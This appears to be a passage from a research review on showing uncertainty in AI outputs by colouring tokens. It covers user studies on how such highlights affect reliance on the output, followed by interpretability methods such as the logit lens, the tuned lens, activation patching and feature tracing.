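The appropriate reliance ratio divides how often people follow good advice by how often they follow bad advice, so it is 1 for people who cannot tell the two apart. With highlights, people rejected bad advice significantly more often (p = 0.01). They also followed good advice less often (p = 0.1) and the ratio rose (p = 0.2), but both changes could be chance. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly.

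Bo and colleagues conclude that, of the three interventions, highlighting had the least effect on reliance. This fits the bean task, where the main change was that fewer people adopted good advice almost completely (30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for plain advice). It fits the logic questions less well, because highlights increased rejection of bad advice more than the reminder did, but people with highlights also seemed to reject more of the good advice.

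Whether that shift helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. If b is the share of bad advice, the change in the share of correct decisions about whether to follow it is

change = 0.18 × b − 0.14 × (1 − b)

taking the figures in the table at face value. When half of the advice is bad, as in the experiment, highlights raise the share of correct decisions from 55 to 57 per cent. When a tenth is bad, they lower it from about 64 to 53 per cent. The break-even point is at 44 per cent bad advice, which is far more than anyone would accept from a useful assistant. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the 0.14 is uncertain and people might respond differently to a model that was usually right.

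Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, and said it gave them less confidence. Highlighting was the only intervention that scored significantly lower on all three measures. Participants spent longer on the highlighted advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after correct ones.

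### More agreement without more accuracy

In a medical task, colouring words instead made people agree with the model more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding yes or no.

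One group of 48 saw plain answers. Another saw each word on a red background, darker for less probable words, and could hover over a word for the exact figure or hide the colour below a chosen threshold. A third group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument.

Word colours raised users' agreement with the language model from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 65.7 per cent without colours and 64.8 per cent with them. These figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions.

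Users' agreement with the model rose from 82.7 to 88.6 per cent when it was right and from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent when it was wrong, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Because the model gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the effects of these increases on users' accuracy cancelled out. The overall effect on agreement is modest and only just significant, and the study tested many outcomes, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

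Word colours did not significantly change how often people clicked links or searched the web. The diagram significantly reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link, from 55.7 to 31.8 per cent. Some participants may have relied on the scores in the diagram instead of checking.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubtful words can increase agreement because the colours reassure people about individual parts of an answer. Most words in fluent text have a high probability, so most of the answer has little or no red, and readers may take the pale parts as confirmed. Several programmers in the Codex study likewise said they assumed code without highlights was correct. *HoT* (2025), which describes a method for highlighting the facts that support an answer, raises a related concern that highlights may lead users to accept wrong answers.

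Even near-perfect highlighting of the tokens on the page cannot mark missing content, because there is no token to colour. The base 7 solution left out a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code without it, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights made programmers more likely to overlook the missing case.

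### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they coloured, how well the colours matched errors, and whether people could check.

| Study | Coloured text | Match with errors | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Measurements | Good, by design | Asking again, which gave the correct figures | Accuracy on the hard pair doubled |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code tokens below 0.694 | Poor | Running tests | No benefit |
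| Sarti and colleagues | Words with unstable probabilities | Better than chance | Reading the original | No consistent gain in speed, more planted errors corrected |
| Bo and colleagues | Words in an argument | Uncertain | Own reasoning only | Less reliance on bad advice, and perhaps on good |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | All words, in shades | Uncertain | Links and web search | More agreement, same accuracy |

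In the shopping task, each colour marked a number that the decision depended on. In the logic and medical tasks, colours could appear on any word of an explanation, including a word like "however", which has several good synonyms and gives the reader nothing to look up when it is red.

In Bo and colleagues' study, it is unclear how well the highlighting matched errors, partly because of how they made the advice. They needed right and wrong advice for the same question and used tailored prompts where they could. If a prompt steered GPT-4o towards a wrong option, the token probabilities would reflect how predictable its argument for that option was, not whether it would have chosen that option on its own. In the medical study, the researchers wanted a realistic display, so they deliberately did not select answers by how well the uncertainty matched the errors.

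Being able to check was not enough. The programmers could run tests, but the low-probability highlights did not direct them to the errors. In the medical study, people could search the web, but the questions were hard for anyone without training. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) describes a further experiment, in which the colours were accurate and checking was easy. Twelve people answered quizzes about fictional company documents. They saw a model's summary of the relevant facts and could open the documents themselves. GPT-5 determined the colours by comparing each sentence with the documents, so they didn't represent token rank or probability. In the full set of 605 sentences, GPT-5 flagged all 104 that contained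 planted errors and only 19 that were correct.

Quiz accuracy was 78.1 per cent without colours, 84.4 per cent with one colour for all suspect sentences, and 87.5 per cent with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims. The extra gain from the second colour could be chance.

Kamei and colleagues then tested the two-colour display on 20 new items, with the labels reversed on half of them. Accuracy was 90.0 per cent with correct labels. With reversed labels it was 78.6 per cent, about the same as with no colours in the main experiment. This suggests that colours help only when they match the errors, but the comparison is not conclusive because the reversed items may have been harder and everyone did this part last.

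### Design lessons

The shopping and document experiments both coloured things a person could check, such as a measurement or a complete claim. A display that did the same would leave connectives, brackets and stock phrases uncoloured even when they had a low probability. It might still need token probabilities to decide which numbers or names to colour, but readers would see less coloured text, and all of it would be facts they could check.

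Those colours should depend on how often similar text has proved wrong, because a raw probability also reflects how many ways there are to phrase something. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that does this for long answers by the open model Qwen3-8B. They had another model check 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 answers against the web. They then trained a simple formula that uses the generation probabilities and similar signals to predict which ones had support. The tool lists the least supported parts first, explains what may be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it.

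In a test with 18 people who could verify only a few statements, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than a plain confidence label on every sentence. Both displays used the same formula, so the improvement came from how the tool presented the results. The experiment cannot show whether the ordering, the explanations or the suggestions helped most.

Users have consistently asked for fewer highlights and more control over them. In preliminary interviews by Mei and colleagues, people wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and set their own threshold for highlighting. Programmers in the Codex study also wanted an adjustable threshold, and many preferred shades of colour to exact percentages. They had little use for a list of alternative tokens because changing one token by hand is quick. They would have liked alternatives for a whole line or block of code.

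A label such as "confidence" needs explaining because people understand it in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about designs that rated confidence in a whole response. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A rank display could invite the same misunderstandings. Its legend should say that the colours show how well the model predicted each token, and that a token without a warning colour may still be wrong.

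The evidence also supports making claims easy to check and telling people plainly to check them. On the logic questions, one fixed sentence did more for appropriate reliance than colouring the tokens, but the benefit did not appear in the bean task and may fade as people get used to the message. Showing documents beside the claims would help more than a general web search if the documents contain the answer, as they did in Kamei and colleagues' experiment.

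Designers should judge a display by the decisions people make with it, because people's opinions of it can be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Participants in Kamei and colleagues' study ranked the display with written explanations as the most useful, but their accuracy with it was 86.9 per cent, no better than with two colours alone. The translators disliked their highlights but corrected more of the planted errors with them.

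Trust ratings have a similar weakness. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual an answer was, and all of them raised users' trust in the model compared with plain text. Trust rose among people who had first judged the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had judged it accurate. Some of that change would be expected whenever people rate something twice, because extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones. A better test would include right and wrong answers in realistic proportions and count how many of each kind users accept.

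## Why a rank does not explain an output

A token's rank describes a model's prediction without explaining how the model produced it. Very different computations can give the same token the same rank, and the colouring shows only the rank.

"Paris" would probably rank first after both "The capital of France is" and "Paris, Paris, Paris,", so GLTR would colour it green in both cases. The first prompt calls for a fact from the training data, while the second only requires copying a word. Editing the prompts should reveal this difference. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the first prompt should make "Rome" rank first, and replacing every "Paris" in the second with an invented word should make that word rank first.

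An explanation of an output would identify which parts of the context mattered, which internal steps produced the output and what would have changed it. A display of token ranks shows none of this directly, although it can help a user test how the context affects the prediction.

### Same answer, different evidence

Two models can agree on an answer and still depend on different parts of the text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this with eleven models and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how far a model leaned towards "yes" as the difference between two log-probabilities:

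lean = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

They then deleted one sentence from the prompt and measured the lean again. The change in the lean is the deleted sentence's leave-one-out attribution. This is a simple form of input attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, a lean (the natural log of their ratio) of 2.08. Removing one sentence from the passage changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4 and lowers the lean to 0.22. The sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.86, a large effect. But "yes" ranks first both times, so its colour in a rank display stays the same.

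For the median pair of models, one model's leans explained 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. The figure for attributions was 45 per cent, and it fell to 17 per cent when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Repeating the sentence measurements gave at least 91 per cent agreement, so noise accounts for little of the difference between models.

The gap between 72 and 45 per cent comes partly from pooling all the questions, because two models that usually answer correctly will lean the same way on most of them. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the figures were 50 per cent for leans and 43 for attributions. Where both models were right, they agreed more closely on attributions than on leans. So models do not always agree less on attributions than on leans, but a shared answer is weak evidence that they used the passage in the same way.

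This is a further problem when an open model supplies the colours for a commercial model's text. Qwen 2.5 14B picked out the sentence that had the most effect on GPT-4o's answer in 82 per cent of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, but in only 47 per cent of the others.

### The case for the display

Even so, a display has an advantage over asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, because the ranks are outputs of the scoring model and cannot be invented afterwards. The chatbot would write a new text, and the reasons in it may have played no part in the original computation. In the authorship tests described earlier, the dates that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited as evidence had almost no effect on its verdicts.

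The list of alternatives is also useful because it shows what else the model might have written. A user who can edit the prompt can run an experiment by seeing how the ranks change.

Llama 3.1 70B completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Changing the landmark to "The Colosseum" changes the completion to "Rome". Suppose a display shows that "Paris" ranks first after the original prompt and sixth after the edited one. Only the landmark differs between the two runs, so changing it caused the change in rank for this model and this pair of prompts.

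Changing the landmark in the prompt does not show which property of the landmark mattered, because the two landmarks differ in location and their names differ in spelling and number of tokens. Trying the Louvre and the Trevi Fountain would help rule out an accident of wording. The test also does not show that the unchanged words were irrelevant, since replacing "city" with "country" would probably put "France" first.

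An edit that leaves the rank unchanged is harder to interpret. It may have changed the token's probability but not its rank, as in the yes-or-no example. The prompt may also contain two clues, either of which is enough to keep the token's rank the same. In "The Eiffel Tower, the symbol of Paris, is in the city of", a user could remove either clue and "Paris" would probably still rank first. A user who tested only one edit at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither clue mattered.

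The comparison also has to use the same continuation for both prompts. If the model writes a new answer for each prompt, the later tokens follow different texts, and differences in their ranks no longer reflect only the edit. If the model reasons before answering, the edit may affect the answer through reasoning that the display does not show.

### Ranks at inner layers

Editing the prompt does not show the model's internal steps. One way to examine them is to compute a token ranking at every layer instead of only at the end.

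At each token position, a model has a list of a few thousand numbers, its state, and each layer adds a correction to this list:

h(n + 1) = h(n) + correction from layer n

The model normally computes its logits from the state after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same step to the state at an earlier layer:

logits at layer n = W × norm(h(n))

Here W is the table that holds each token's list of numbers, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. Sorting the logits gives every token a rank at every layer. The ranks at the last layer are the model's real ranks, while those at earlier layers are the ranks the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

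In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens using GPT-2. The top-ranked tokens were often nonsense in the first layers, then plausible words of the right type, then better guesses. When the text broke off at "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". In another example, the correct next word was "plasma", which had appeared in the previous sentence, but it stayed far down the ranking until the last few layers. Nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what the model is doing.

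*Finding the Words to Say* (Alammar, 2021) presents Ecco, an open-source tool that turns these rankings into a coloured grid. Each column is an output token, each row is a layer, and the colour shows the token's rank at that layer. In one example, GPT-2 continued a numbered list of European Union countries. Full stops and line breaks ranked first from the first layer onwards, the numbers settled at about the tenth layer, and country names emerged only in the last five.

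The list also included Chile, which is not in the European Union. Chile ranked 43rd at the last layer, so Alammar attributes the mistake to sampling rather than to the model. Here the rank does explain part of the output, because greedy decoding would have avoided that token. This explanation requires only the last row of the grid, and GLTR would also show the low rank by colouring "Chile" yellow.

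The other rows are harder to interpret. After "The keys to the cabinet", a small model ranked "is" above the correct "are" at its first five layers and reversed the order at the sixth and last. Alammar points out that the picture does not show whether the last layer is mostly responsible for the reversal or is only where the combined effect of several layers becomes visible.

### Adding information flow

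*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) adds a diagram of how information might move through the model. The tool first shows a grid of decoded tokens. Some models use one table of numbers to read tokens and another to write them, so the tool blends the two, relying more on the reading table at early layers and the writing table at late ones.

The second view draws bands between the model's components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part of each layer transforms the state at one position. The width of a band depends on the size of each component's correction:

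attention's share = size of its correction / (size of its correction + size of the state before it)

Brunello and colleagues used the tool to examine an error by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the fourth-to-last layer, the output of the feed-forward part decoded as "8", the digit that should have come next, but the model wrote "3". They suggest the model had probably computed the right digit and then lost it. When they inserted the pattern for "8" into the state, the model wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order and an extra 3 at the end.

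This does not confirm their diagnosis, because inserting an "8" near the end of the computation could produce an "8" whatever had caused the mistake. They also took the late appearance of the wrong digit as a sign of low confidence. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) supports this only weakly. In its tests, wrong answers tended to settle at later layers, but 80 per cent of the correlations were below 0.3.

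The band widths need similar caution, because a small correction can affect the output more than a large one. The diagram also uses attention to divide the flow between positions. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns were very similar across models, yet one model's attention explained a median of only 0.2 per cent of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another's answers. Brunello and colleagues describe causal analysis as work in progress.

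### Why early readings mislead

The logit lens works only if a layer's state has the same format as the final layer's. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the formats often differ. In two models, the top-ranked token at more than half the layers was often the input token, which is seldom a plausible next word.

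"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also compares each token's average probability under the logit lens with its average in the model's real output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. A token can therefore rise in rank through the layers because the lens becomes less biased, rather than because the model's prediction changes.

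*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly uncommon ones when read with the logit lens. This is probably because the vocabulary contains so many uncommon tokens and the lens cannot decode those layers.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues propose as a correction, translates the state before decoding it:

logits at layer n = W × norm(A(n) × h(n) + b(n))

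For each layer, a short training run finds the table A(n) and the list b(n) that bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final output, without changing the model. The corrected readings had much less bias. To check that the lens relied on information the model used, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of the state. At one layer of a Pythia model, the parts that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output (correlation 0.89).

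However, a lens trained to match the final output can show that output instead of what a middle layer represents. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the state at a middle layer may represent a spider, but a tuned lens could learn that such states usually lead to "8" and rank "8" first. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports this tendency to "skip ahead" to the output.

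The paper proposes the Jacobian lens instead. It measures how a small change in a layer's state affects the tokens the model produces at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. On the spider prompt, the lens ranked "spider" near the top at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Readings from about the first third of the layers were noisy.

Different lenses can give very different ranks for the same state. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* measured how each layer of GPT-2 ranked the token that the model finally put first. The token's median rank was in the thousands at early layers under the Jacobian lens, but between 1 and 43 at every layer under the logit lens. The test does not settle which lens is better, because the Jacobian lens is designed to find concepts the model may use later, not only its next token. *A Review of Anthropic's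 Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the main results on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B, but predicts many false positives in practice.

### Changing the internal state

A lens shows what someone can read from a state, which may differ from what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal for this reason. To find causes, researchers have to change the state and observe the output.

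*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people without programming experience do activation patching, which means copying a model's internal state from one prompt into another. The tool runs the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts side by side and shows each layer's top-ranked tokens. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, the state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. If a user drags this state onto the last token of "Colosseum" at the same layer, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

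The result shows that the copied state carried enough information to change the answer in that context, but the information may also exist elsewhere, and the same layer may not matter for other landmarks. Researchers would repeat the test across many layers, positions and prompts to check. In a study with 61 non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues could not establish whether people learned more from the tool than from an existing one that explains a model's architecture.

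The Anthropic researchers made a similar change to the spider prompt. They swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first 70 per cent of the time across 50 questions with an unstated middle step.

Another of their experiments shows that a word can rank high inside the model without the output depending on it. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language ranked near the top of the lens whatever the task. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the same swap had no effect, and the model carried on in Spanish.

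Tokens are also awkward units for describing what happens inside a model. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the example "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where the next word is "bug", meaning a software fault. A score for the token "bug" does not distinguish this meaning from the insect. The paper's method splits the score into contributions from features, which are patterns in the model's state that can correspond to a meaning or a grammatical role.

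Feature tracing follows how some features influence others. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in multiple steps and plans rhymes. The methods in this section need different levels of access because they address different questions.

| Method | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank display | Where did this token stand in the prediction? | Order of the leading tokens |
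| Input attribution | Which parts of the context affected the prediction? | Probabilities for edited prompts |
| Logit lens and Ecco | Where would this token rank if the model stopped at this layer? | Internal states |
| Activation patching | Does this internal state affect the output? | Ability to change internal states |
| Feature tracing | Which internal concepts led to others, and to the output? | Internal states and a set of identified features |

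Outsiders can use only the first two on a commercial model, and only if its interface returns the numbers. Chlenski and colleagues could measure attributions for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but not for the Claude models.
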